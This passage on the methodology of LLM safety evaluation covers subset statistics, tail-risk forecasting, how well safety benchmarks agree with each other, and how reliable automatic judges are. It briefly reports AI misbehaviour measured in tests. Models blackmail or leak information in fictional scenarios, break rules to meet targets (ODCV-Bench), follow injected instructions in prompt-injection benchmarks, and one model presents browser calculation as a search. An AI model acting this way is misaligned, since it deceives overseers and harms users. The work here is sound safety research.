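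Real models can improve on one kind of harm while getting worse on another. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used automatic graders to count disallowed answers in ChatGPT as OpenAI replaced one model with the next. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, hateful content rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 answers, while help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7. In a pooled rate, these changes would partly cancel out. Published scores are often pooled anyway. Yu and colleagues give the example of HarmBench, which reports one attack success rate for very different kinds of request.

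### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model passes every item in a random subset. If its true failure rate is *p*, each item has a chance of 1 − *p* of a safe answer, and *n* items all come out safe with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The evaluator looks for the highest *p* at which such a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Any higher failure rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the evaluator rules it out at the usual 95% confidence level.

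| Random items, all safe | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a model passes all *n* randomly chosen items, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is close enough to 3/*n* when *n* is more than about 30. Ten adaptively chosen items were enough to rank models well on HarmBench, but a model that passes ten random items could still fail a quarter of the suite.

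The bound holds only if the items are drawn at random from a defined population. If the evaluator chose the ten items because they were the most informative, the formula gives no bound, because the omitted items had no chance of selection and may be the ones this model fails. A random sample of 3,000 benchmark items with no failures bounds the failure rate on that benchmark, not on the messages users will send.

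### Failures in a single category

A small subset can easily miss a concentrated weakness like model S's. A random subset of 100 items contains one of S's 40 failures on average, but about 36% of such subsets contain none and would give S a perfect score.

Suppose the evaluator uses a chosen subset with only two weapons items. If the items are chosen independently of where S fails, S handles both safely with probability 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.85. Adding items from the other seven categories doesn't help catch the failures, because S passes all of those. The real probability could be lower if the chosen items are hard and S fails mostly hard ones, or close to 1 if S fails the easy requests that the selection left out.

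The evaluator needs 35 random weapons items to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Since nobody knows beforehand which category will be weak, the evaluator needs 35 items from each, or 280 in all. A plain random draw of 280 from the whole suite would do almost as well, but only because the categories are equally large. If the weapons category had 100 of the suite's 4,000 items, the plain draw would include about seven of them.

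### Failures on items that past models passed

Because selection by information or disagreement leaves out most of the items that past models handled safely, it can hide a new model's decline. In this constructed category, a developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further, for a particular use) and compares the new version with the old:

| | Items | Failures, old version | Failures, new version |
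|---|---|---|---|
| Past models differed | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| All past models passed | 450 | 0 | 90 |
| Whole category | 500 | 10 (2%) | 100 (20%) |
| Subset, chosen from the first row | 10 | 2 | 2 |

The failure rate in the category has risen tenfold, but the subset shows no change. Ten random items from the category would have included at least one of the new version's failures about 90% of the time.

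This is an inference from how the methods work, because no published study appears to have built a subset from past models' results and tested it on a model that had become worse on the omitted items. The existing held-out tests could hardly reveal the problem. The items that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped had the same result for every model, so no held-out model could have failed one that the others passed. Spagliardi and colleagues measured success only as rank agreement, which can stay high when one model has a new weakness.

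There is better evidence that models can lose safe behavior they once had. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 45 quantized versions of six small open models with less compressed versions of the same models. In nine of the 45, a measure of text quality rose or fell by less than 2 percentage points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points, with the largest drop in a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. When a second language model relabelled 11,470 answers, none of the nine cases changed. The study didn't test subsets or break the refusals down by category, and a drop of 68 points would show up in almost any subset with ordinary harmful requests. It does show that routine quantization can greatly reduce refusals without much loss in measured text quality.

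Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) reports results by category for two models trained on reasoning and on medical assistance. Harmful answers increased in all 11 categories of the HEx-PHI benchmark, with the largest increases in three, including fraud. This unevenness supports testing every category. However, a subset is less likely to completely miss a decline that affects every category, so the table above describes a bad case, not necessarily a typical one.

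The closest real example is OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of prompts from real use that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared results on these prompts with rates in actual use after three model changes. Extremist content in actual use went from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 answers, then to 0.8, then to 4.6, but the failure rate on the extremism prompts in the set was 0% for all four models. In 13 cases, a category's rate in actual use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 of them, compared with 12 for random past conversations answered again by the new model.

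Three of the six errors on the chosen prompts were the extremism cases. These rest on few answers, since a rate of 0.1 per 100,000 is about one in a million. OpenAI also chose the prompts because earlier models had failed on them, not for their statistical information. The comparison still shows that prompts chosen this way can miss a change that shows up in random traffic.

### Severity

A pass-or-fail label also doesn't show how bad each failure was. Suppose two models each fail 4 of the 500 weapons items, a failure rate of 0.8%. The first gives vague, widely known advice all four times. The second does so three times and once gives instructions that would work.

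One remedy is to weight each failure by severity and add up the weights. With weights of 1 for a minor failure and 10 for a grave one, the second model scores 13 and the first scores 4. But a model with 20 minor failures would score worse than the one that gave working instructions, and a weight of 1,000 for a grave failure would reverse that order. The result depends on the weights, which rarely have a firm basis. Of the 36 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues found to distinguish levels of severity, only 14 included a principled reason for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard.

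Setting separate limits for minor and grave failures avoids this problem. An evaluator might allow a 2% rate of minor failures, such as insults, in a category but no grave ones, such as weapon recipes, so that no number of harmless answers can make up for a dangerous one. The evaluator still has to define which failures are grave, but doesn't have to decide how many minor failures are as bad as one grave failure.

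Severity also has to guide the choice of items, because the usual selection rules don't account for it. The information formula includes an item's difficulty and discrimination but not the harm a failure could cause. Developers probably train hardest against the most harmful requests, so most models refuse them and the items look uninformative. A subset chosen only for information may therefore leave out the items where a single failure would matter most.

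### Rare failures over many attempts and many users

Some failures are too rare to appear reliably in even a large random subset. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 100,000 messages, a random sample of 3,000 messages will produce no dangerous answers 97% of the time. If the model receives a million messages a day, it will give about ten dangerous answers a day.

Repeating a prompt can reveal part of this risk. Many safety tests record only one answer per item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did so at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model's answers as predictable as possible. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, from five small open models:

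| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single most likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B look equally safe in the first column but not in the second. But the second column depends heavily on the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of the requests as having a harmful answer even if every answer were safe.

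Sampling 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also developed a method that needs 10 to 20 times fewer. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from this altered model, and weight each answer to correct for how much less likely the original model was to give it. The method requires access to the model's weights.

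Another model then reworded each request 25 times without trying to attack the target. One request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated chance of about 1 in 8 million of getting a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B. For its most successful rewording, the chance was 28%. A single item can therefore be a poor guide to how a model will respond to nearly identical requests from users.

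Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address the other side of the problem, which is the number of different prompts. Their method predicts the worst prompt in a large deployment from a much smaller test:

1. Draw 100 to 1,000 prompts from the same source as the prompts expected in use.
2. For each prompt, estimate the probability that the model gives the unwanted answer, even if that probability is tiny.
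3. Take the ten highest probabilities and fit a line that relates them to how rare such prompts are.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

If *p* is the riskiest prompt's probability of producing the answer, plotting −log(−log *p*) against the logarithm of the number of prompts gives a straight line. In a constructed example, the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, so a tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. Two more tenfold increases shrink it to about −1.8, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts should produce the answer about once in 60 attempts, although the test may not have produced it at all.

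Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

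Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the method predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time, and it was right in 75% of cases. All the tests assume that prompts in use come from the same source as the test prompts, which doesn't hold for attackers who adapt to the model. A subset of prompts chosen to be informative also breaks this assumption, so it can't supply the data for this kind of forecast.

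*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models use extreme amounts of computing resources, and these estimates also vary substantially with the distribution of prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score such estimates that can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates. It also gives a finite penalty to an estimate of exactly zero, which is what a plain count gives when a test finds no failures.

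OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) uses far more prompts and takes them from real conversations. Williams and colleagues had each new model answer the last message of past ChatGPT conversations and used the failure rates to forecast the rates after release. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better overall than assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model, though they did better where rates had changed a lot.

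Even this method can't measure behavior rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and OpenAI still recommends targeted tests for rare, severe harms. With no failures in about 700,000 answers, the zero-failure bound would be about 1 in 230,000. But Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind of misbehavior only after ten occurrences, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. These assumptions raised the lowest rate they could rule out for new misbehavior to about 1 in 35,000.

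Yu and colleagues suggest treating benchmark rates as lower bounds on deployment risk and multiplying them by a safety margin. But a benchmark can also overstate how often harm occurs in use. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 15.9% of the hate prompts OpenAI selected, but hateful content made up only 0.038% of its answers in ChatGPT. A margin makes sense for harms the benchmark doesn't cover, but the evaluator should apply it to an estimate of the rate in use.

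### Failing a model takes less evidence than clearing it

An evaluator can still use a small subset to reject a model quickly. If the model gives working instructions for a weapon, and a person confirms that the scorer was right, the model has failed any rule that allows no such answers, however the item was chosen.

The same holds for a limit on the failure rate. Suppose the limit is 0.5% of the 4,000 items, or 20 failures, and the evaluator runs 50 items chosen because earlier models failed them. If the model fails 30, the evaluator can stop there, because the failure rate on the full suite will be at least 30/4,000, or 0.75%, even if the model passes everything else. If it fails 10, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.25%, so the result is a warning but doesn't show that the model exceeds the limit.

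If the model passes all 50 items, its results on the other 3,950 are still unknown. Without a random draw, the 50 results alone are consistent with any failure rate on the full suite from 0% to 98.75%. The evaluator could narrow that range by assuming that the model resembles its predecessors, but a release test is supposed to check that assumption. Items chosen to expose failures are therefore useful at the start of an evaluation, when rejecting a model saves the most work, but passing them only justifies continuing the evaluation.

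### Building a subset for pass-or-fail decisions

The evaluator should first set a minimum number of random items for every category, based on the limit for that category. If a single failure means rejection, a limit of 5% takes 59 items. That rule would also reject many good models, so it often makes sense to test more items and allow a few failures. Each row below gives a model with a true failure rate of 5% at most a 5% chance of passing:

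| Failures allowed | Random items in the category | Chance that a model with a true rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

A model that has to pass all eight categories takes this test eight times. With 59 items per category, a model with a true failure rate of 1% in every category would pass all eight less than 1% of the time. With 153 items per category, it would pass all eight 57% of the time, but the subset would have 1,224 items, nearly a third of the suite. The extra categories don't make it easier for a bad model to pass, because it still has to pass in its worst category. These sizes suit minor failures, since a limit of 1% takes 299 items per category even under the strictest rule.

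Before seeing any results, the evaluator should draw the random part of the subset from the complete list of items, including those that every past model passed. A separate informative part can contain the items that best distinguish models or that earlier models failed. The evaluator should report the two parts separately, since only the random part can be used to estimate the failure rate. Failures in the informative part still count towards rejection.

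Grave harms need a third group of items that the evaluator always runs, whatever their difficulty or discrimination. People who know the harm should choose these items by how much damage a failure could do, and include both plain and disguised requests. The evaluator can run them first and repeat each one several times at the temperature users will get. For example, if the evaluator runs 100 items 30 times each and all 3,000 answers are safe, the average chance of an unsafe answer on those items is at most 0.1%, at the same 95% level. A single item could still fail in nearly 10% of attempts, so the evaluator needs more repeats to rule that out for a particular request.

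## Checking what the full suite itself measures

Held-out tests and rank correlations use the full suite's result as the correct answer. If the suite measures safety badly, a subset that reproduces its results perfectly measures safety just as badly. For example, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a suite made up only of harmful requests, and on any subset of it.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, distinguishes reliability (whether a test gives the same result when repeated) from validity (whether it measures what it claims to measure). A benchmark can be reliable and still leave out part of its subject. Yu and colleagues describe safety benchmarks as proxies of proxies, because a set of prompts stands in for safety and a score stands in for the model's answers. A subset adds another substitution, and comparing the subset with the full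 suite tests only that substitution.

### What eight safety benchmarks have in common

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues examined whether the eight benchmarks in their suite measure one thing or several. They had fitted IRT to each benchmark separately, so each of 134 models had eight ability estimates. They analyzed these with factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities, called factors, that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. If all eight benchmarks measured a single kind of safety, one factor would account for most of the differences between models. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

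| Factor | Benchmarks | Type of scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text similarity, classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Fixed strings |

Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, so the second benchmark adds little to a ranking based on the first. Both correlate negatively (between −0.67 and −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, whose requests are harmless. Models that refuse harmful requests more often therefore tend to refuse harmless ones more often too. Refusal strictness is almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01) but overlaps considerably with contextual harm (0.65).

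Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that the factor names summarize which benchmarks group together and are not necessarily validated constructs (attributes that a test is meant to measure). They are confident that there are at least two factors but can't determine whether there are two or three.

Some of the groups are hard to explain by content. For example, Do-Not-Answer consists of harmful requests but groups with TruthfulQA. The groups also match the types of scorer (see the last column of the table), so part of a factor could come from errors that similar scorers share rather than from the models' behavior. An evaluator could test this by rescoring the answers to all the harmful-request benchmarks with the same judge. If Do-Not-Answer then grouped with HarmBench, the original scorers probably caused the separation.

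### How an average hides a trade-off

Here is a constructed suite with two similar benchmarks of harmful requests and one of harmless requests:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, benchmark 1 | 70% | 95% |
| Harmful requests refused, benchmark 2 | 70% | 95% |
| Harmless requests answered | 90% | 40% |
| Average | 76.7% | 76.7% |

Models A and B have the same average score, although A refuses 10% of the harmless requests and B refuses 60%. Because two of the three benchmarks reward the same behavior, one extra point on each makes up for a loss of two points on harmless requests. If the evaluator counted those two benchmarks as one, A would score 80% and B 67.5%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that any combined score requires choosing how much each outcome is worth. They recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any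 average.

Leaderboards publish such averages anyway. HELM Safety averages five benchmarks into one score, and *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports that people commonly read this score as a measurement of a model's safety.

A subset chosen to correlate with a suite's average score can omit a whole factor and still correlate highly with that average. Suppose a suite averages five benchmarks. Four measure refusal and give any one model identical scores, while the fifth measures truthfulness, which is uncorrelated with refusal. If scores on all five are equally spread across models, a subset that measured refusal perfectly and contained no truthfulness items would still have a correlation of 0.8/√(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.97 with the average. Adding truthfulness items could raise that correlation by at most 0.03, so a selection method that maximizes it may include few or none.

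Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect. Their short truthfulness test ranked models on TruthfulQA with a ρ of 0.73. When they spread the same number of items across all eight benchmarks, ρ fell to 0.60.

Opposed benchmarks also make an average harder to reproduce with a small subset. A model's high score on one benchmark offsets its low score on another, so different models have similar averages and sampling error can change their order. For the average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, 25 adaptively chosen items reached a ρ of 0.79. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores, so that refusing raised the score on all three, ρ rose to 0.96. For the average of all eight benchmarks, the same reversal raised the ρ of 25 random items from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any selection method provided.

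The reversed average is easier to reproduce because it measures only how readily a model refuses. A model that refused every request would come first, so the reversed average isn't a better safety score. For a release decision, OR-Bench-Hard needs its own score and limit.

### Agent benchmarks that disagree

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether one agent-safety benchmark can stand in for another when a developer chooses a model. They ran four:

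- R-Judge asks a model to judge whether recorded agent sessions are unsafe.
- InjecAgent and AgentDojo test resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email.
- AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

Only five models have AgentDojo results, so the main comparison covers 18 models on the other three benchmarks. These are the ranks of five of them, with 1 as the safest:

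| | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 13 | 7 |
| Mistral Nemo | 5 | 16 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 17 | 1 |

Model rankings on R-Judge and InjecAgent had a ρ of 0.30, those on R-Judge and AgentHarm 0.02, and those on InjecAgent and AgentHarm −0.33. The R-Judge rankings use specificity, the share of harmless sessions that a model correctly judges harmless. Adding items would probably not bring the rankings closer, because when Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's items in half, the two halves ranked the models almost identically. They expected the benchmarks to disagree because each tests different behaviors, and they don't consider the disagreement a fault in any of them. But even a perfect short version of AgentHarm would be a poor guide to how models handle prompt injection.

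Llama 3.1 8B's first place may also partly reflect weak ability, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. The model had the second-lowest score of the 18 on GPQA's science questions. On InjecAgent, it gave valid output for only 116 of 300 items and resisted 32% of the attacks on those 116. Its score across all 300 would be 74% if invalid output counted as safe and 12% if it counted as a successful attack.

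The official R-Judge score has a different problem. It is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe sessions that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

About 52.7% of the R-Judge sessions are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results have a lower F1, even though all five can tell safe from unsafe sessions to some extent. The program's balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe sessions it judges correctly, is 0.5, the same as chance.

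A small subset can make this worse if its mix of items differs from the full suite's. If 80% of the subset's sessions were unsafe, the program would get an F1 of 0.89.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 agent-safety benchmarks and ran 12 newer models on four of them: AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet performance targets. The four resulting model rankings showed little agreement (Kendall's *W* = 0.10, p = 0.94). Grok 4.20 had the highest failure rates on AgentHarm (74%) and ODCV-Bench (67%) but the lowest on AgentDojo (40%). Claude Opus 4.6 failed 6% on AgentHarm, 12% on ODCV-Bench and 100% on AgentDojo.

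These figures are weaker evidence of disagreement than they seem. Ten of the 12 models had a failure rate of zero on InjecAgent, so it hardly distinguishes between the models. Three of those ten, including Claude Opus 4.6, followed every injected instruction on AgentDojo, although both benchmarks test prompt injection. Li and colleagues consider the AgentDojo results genuine because the models rank similarly across most of its simulated workplaces, but a scoring error that affected all the workplaces would produce the same pattern.

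Recalculating *W* from the published scores, with the usual correction for ties, gives about 0.19, which is still below the average of 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. If the AgentDojo scale were reversed, *W* would be about 0.56. The finding therefore depends heavily on one benchmark, though this doesn't prove there is an error. An evaluator could read a few dozen AgentDojo transcripts to check whether the agents followed the injected instructions.

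Disagreement also occurs outside agent evaluations. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), an audit of 56 benchmarks, compared model rankings across benchmarks with the same concept label. The rankings agreed consistently for capability concepts but not for safety concepts. A safety concept may have several dimensions, so the audit doesn't treat this disagreement as evidence that the benchmarks are poorly constructed. To decide which benchmarks belong together, an evaluator therefore has to look at models' results as well as the labels.

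### Safety scores and general capability

A safety benchmark may mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that, across dozens of models, many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability and training compute. A developer could then present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. A subset could also reproduce the suite's ranking just by identifying the more capable models.

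The newer results of Wang and colleagues are more mixed. They measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, which test knowledge and reasoning but not tool use or planning. On R-Judge, the relationship between capability and score depended on the metric. MMLU had a correlation of 0.76 with F1 and 0.71 with balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 with specificity.

Capability also correlated differently with different kinds of safety. In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information, more capable models tended to behave worse. The correlation between capability and safety was −0.44 across 21 models but only −0.16 across 40, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. For safety under jailbreaks, the correlation was 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41.

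Models with similar capability scores can still differ greatly in safety. Among three such models, o3-mini behaved safely in 99% of its decisions in the blackmail and leaking scenarios, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

A correlation with capability isn't always a defect, either. On WMDP, where correct answers count as failures, more capable models should do worse.

To see how much capability matters for a suite, the evaluator can rank the reference models by a general capability score and compare that ranking with the suite's. If the capability score has a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.85 with the full suite and the subset has one of 0.90, the subset's high agreement is weak evidence that it measures anything specific to safety.

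### Comparing a benchmark with an outside result

Another way to check a benchmark is to compare it with a different test of the same behavior. Wang and colleagues gave models 50 forbidden requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, each in three jailbreak templates. After they adjusted for capability, safety on AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with safety on these requests across 19 models. The correlation was 0.21 for InjecAgent and −0.11 for R-Judge specificity.

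AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure compliance with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the result as convergent evidence, meaning that two tests of a similar behavior agree, not as evidence that AgentHarm measures safety in general. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Two other models had no usable AgentHarm result, and if both had scored 0.90 for safety, the interval would have run from −0.22 to 0.90.

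A subset may not share the full suite's relationship with an outside result. If the suite correlates at 0.7 with the outside result and the subset correlates at 0.9 with the suite, the subset's correlation with the outside result could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.94. The evaluator should calculate that correlation directly from the subset's scores.

### When an imperfect suite is still worth reproducing

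An imperfect suite may still be the agreed standard for a decision. Yu and colleagues note that AIR-Bench 2024 takes its risk categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. A company that has promised to run such a suite before release has good reason to want an early estimate of the result, even if its developers think the suite leaves out important harms. A shared standard also makes results comparable between developers, which is one reason Li and colleagues propose a common set of eight to ten agent-safety benchmarks.

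This defence is sound, but it covers only predictions about the suite. A good subset can indicate that a model will probably pass it, but concluding that the model is safe requires separate evidence that passing means less harm in use. Yu and colleagues calculate that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in risk, depending on how often harmful situations arise in practice. Even a subset that matched the suite exactly would give those systems similar scores.

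### Checks before compressing

Most of these checks need only the reference models' full results, which the evaluator often has already.

1. **Try trivial policies on the scoring formula.** A program that refuses everything scores 100% on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of 67%. If such a program beats real models, the evaluator should change the metric before choosing any items.
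2. **Correlate every pair of benchmarks.** This takes at least several dozen models. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found what looked like a strong trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm (−0.64), but with 18 models it disappeared. The evaluator should also repeat the calculation without each developer's models in turn, because one company's models can create or hide a correlation.
3. **Build one subset per construct.** Benchmarks belong together if they test similar behavior and their scores rise and fall together. Each subset then gets its own score and, for a release decision, its own limit.
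4. **Keep opposed benchmarks apart.** HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard fall on the same factor, but they need separate subsets so that a gain on one can't hide a loss on the other.
5. **Check the coverage of benchmarks that look redundant.** Dropping SORRY-Bench would save 438 items and barely change a ranking based on HarmBench. For a pass-or-fail decision, the evaluator should first make sure that HarmBench covers the same kinds of harm.
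6. **Choose outside results in advance.** At least one should measure the same behavior with different prompts and a different scorer, so that a high correlation is expected. Another should measure something that ought to be unrelated, such as success on ordinary tasks. If the subset predicts ordinary task success as well as it predicts compliance with harmful requests, it probably measures general capability more than safety.

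## Choosing an automatic scorer and knowing how it fails

A good subset reproduces the labels that the full suite's scorer would give, including the wrong ones. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had one language model judge the same answers using twelve wordings of one rubric (the written rules for labelling). The failure rate of one tested model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording. Sampling error in a random subset of 100 items would rarely produce a gap that wide.

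### From phrase lists to human raters

The scorer that takes the least compute searches each answer for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". If it finds one, it records a refusal. Otherwise it counts the answer as compliance.

The next option is a trained classifier, which learns from labeled examples. The common ones for safety are fairly small language models. The HarmBench classifier is a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, and the main version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion. Such a classifier takes the request and the answer and returns a label. What it labels harmful depends largely on its training examples.

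An evaluator can also use a general language model as the judge by giving it written instructions. A small judge with a few billion parameters can run on the evaluator's own hardware. A large commercial one costs more per answer but can follow a longer rubric, which may include a definition of harm, descriptions of borderline cases and a requirement to give reasons. In half of Zhang's wordings, the judge had to split each answer into separate claims and assess each one.

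Human raters are the most expensive option, and their labels also depend on their instructions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which tested four automatic scorers, required its hired raters to pass a ten-question quiz. They then rated answers from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and answers rated 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers checked 90 ratings and agreed with 95% of the resulting labels. The instructions asked about compliance, so a recipe that would not work still counted as harmful.

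One suite often combines several kinds of scorer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the scorer that each of their eight benchmarks prescribes:

| Scorer | Benchmarks | Items | Share of suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 720 | 14% |
| Text similarity to reference answers | TruthfulQA | 817 | 16% |
| Trained classifier | Do-Not-Answer | 802 | 16% |
| Language model fine-tuned as a judge | SORRY-Bench | 438 | 9% |
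| General language model as judge | HarmBench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | 2,290 | 45% |

An evaluator who picks 100 items from this suite should count how many come from each row. If 40 of them depend on phrase lists, the subset will have different scoring errors from the full suite, where 14% of items do. The same mistake can push scores on two benchmarks in opposite directions. If a judge mistakes vague answers for refusals, a model looks safer on HarmBench and less safe on OR-Bench-Hard, where refusing is the failure.

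### Where cheap scorers work well

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) compared four classifiers with the majority label of three people on 100 answers, half of them harmful. WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters, matched the majority label on 93 answers, and Llama Guard 3 matched it on 92. WildGuard missed one of the 50 harmful answers and Llama Guard 3 missed two, and each wrongly flagged six harmless ones. A classifier this accurate may be enough for a screening test made up of plain requests in English that a model either refuses or answers.

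Larger classifiers aren't always better. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 classifiers on the answers of recent reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. YuFeng-XGuard, with 0.6 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 82%, compared with 63% for Llama Guard 4, which is 20 times as large.

Results from cheap scorers are also easier to reproduce. A phrase list gives the same label every time, and an evaluator can keep a copy of an open classifier for years. *A Coin Flip for Safety* avoided testing commercial models partly because companies often change or withdraw them without notice. It also reports that sending harmful text to these services frequently led to account suspensions.

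How much computation a lighter scorer saves depends on what else the test has to run. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, tested models in conversations where a second model played the user and a third judged the transcript. When the same large local model served as both user and judge, judging took about 18% of all tokens, so most of the computation would have remained even if judging had required none.

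The study also shows that detecting large safety differences doesn't require a commercial judge. With local judges of 35 or 122 billion parameters, a normally trained model scored as safer than a copy with its refusals removed in at least 89% of comparisons between individual runs. Most release decisions involve smaller differences.

### Refusals that are not refusals

For a harmless illustration, suppose that a test forbids a model to give out a pancake recipe. The answers below are constructed:

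| Answer | Phrase list | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | Safe | Safe |
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with that. Mix 200 g of flour with two eggs…" | Safe | Unsafe |
| "Pancakes are best left to a professional." | Unsafe | Safe |
| "Mix 200 g of flour with two eggs…" | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The second answer is a miss and the third is a false alarm. Both errors occur because the program only checks for a phrase. A model trained to word its refusals differently can therefore appear to have become less safe.

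Language models acting as judges can make the first of these errors too. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) showed 11 judges pairs of answers that were identical except for an apology added to the start of one. The judges had to say which was safer or call a tie, and a tie was always correct. Nine favoured the copy with the apology by a net 39 percentage points or more, and GPT-4 Turbo favoured it by 97. Command R favoured the copy without the apology by 49 points.

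When the judges instead compared different answers from two models, adding the apology to one model's answers changed its win rate by at most 15 points. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and they compared pairs of answers, whereas most safety suites label one answer at a time, but the result is still a good reason to test a newer judge for the same weakness.

To find these errors, the evaluator can sort the answers labelled as refusals by length and read the longest first, since genuine refusals are often short. Very short answers labelled unsafe are often refusals with unfamiliar wording.

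### Answers that sound harmful but are useless

An answer may sound cooperative without containing anything usable. "The secret of a great pancake is to combine the right ingredients and apply heat with confidence" doesn't explain how to make a pancake, but a judge that looks for willingness to help could label it unsafe. The title of the 2024 paper that introduced the StrongREJECT benchmark calls such cases "empty jailbreaks".

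*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows how many false alarms a scorer can still raise. The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, directly and with four kinds of attack. They ran StrongREJECT's trained judge over the answers and had people label 6,642 that it had flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The paper's text says 78%, but its counts show that this is the share people did not consider harmful.) The share that could help someone was probably even lower, because people counted faulty instructions as harmful.

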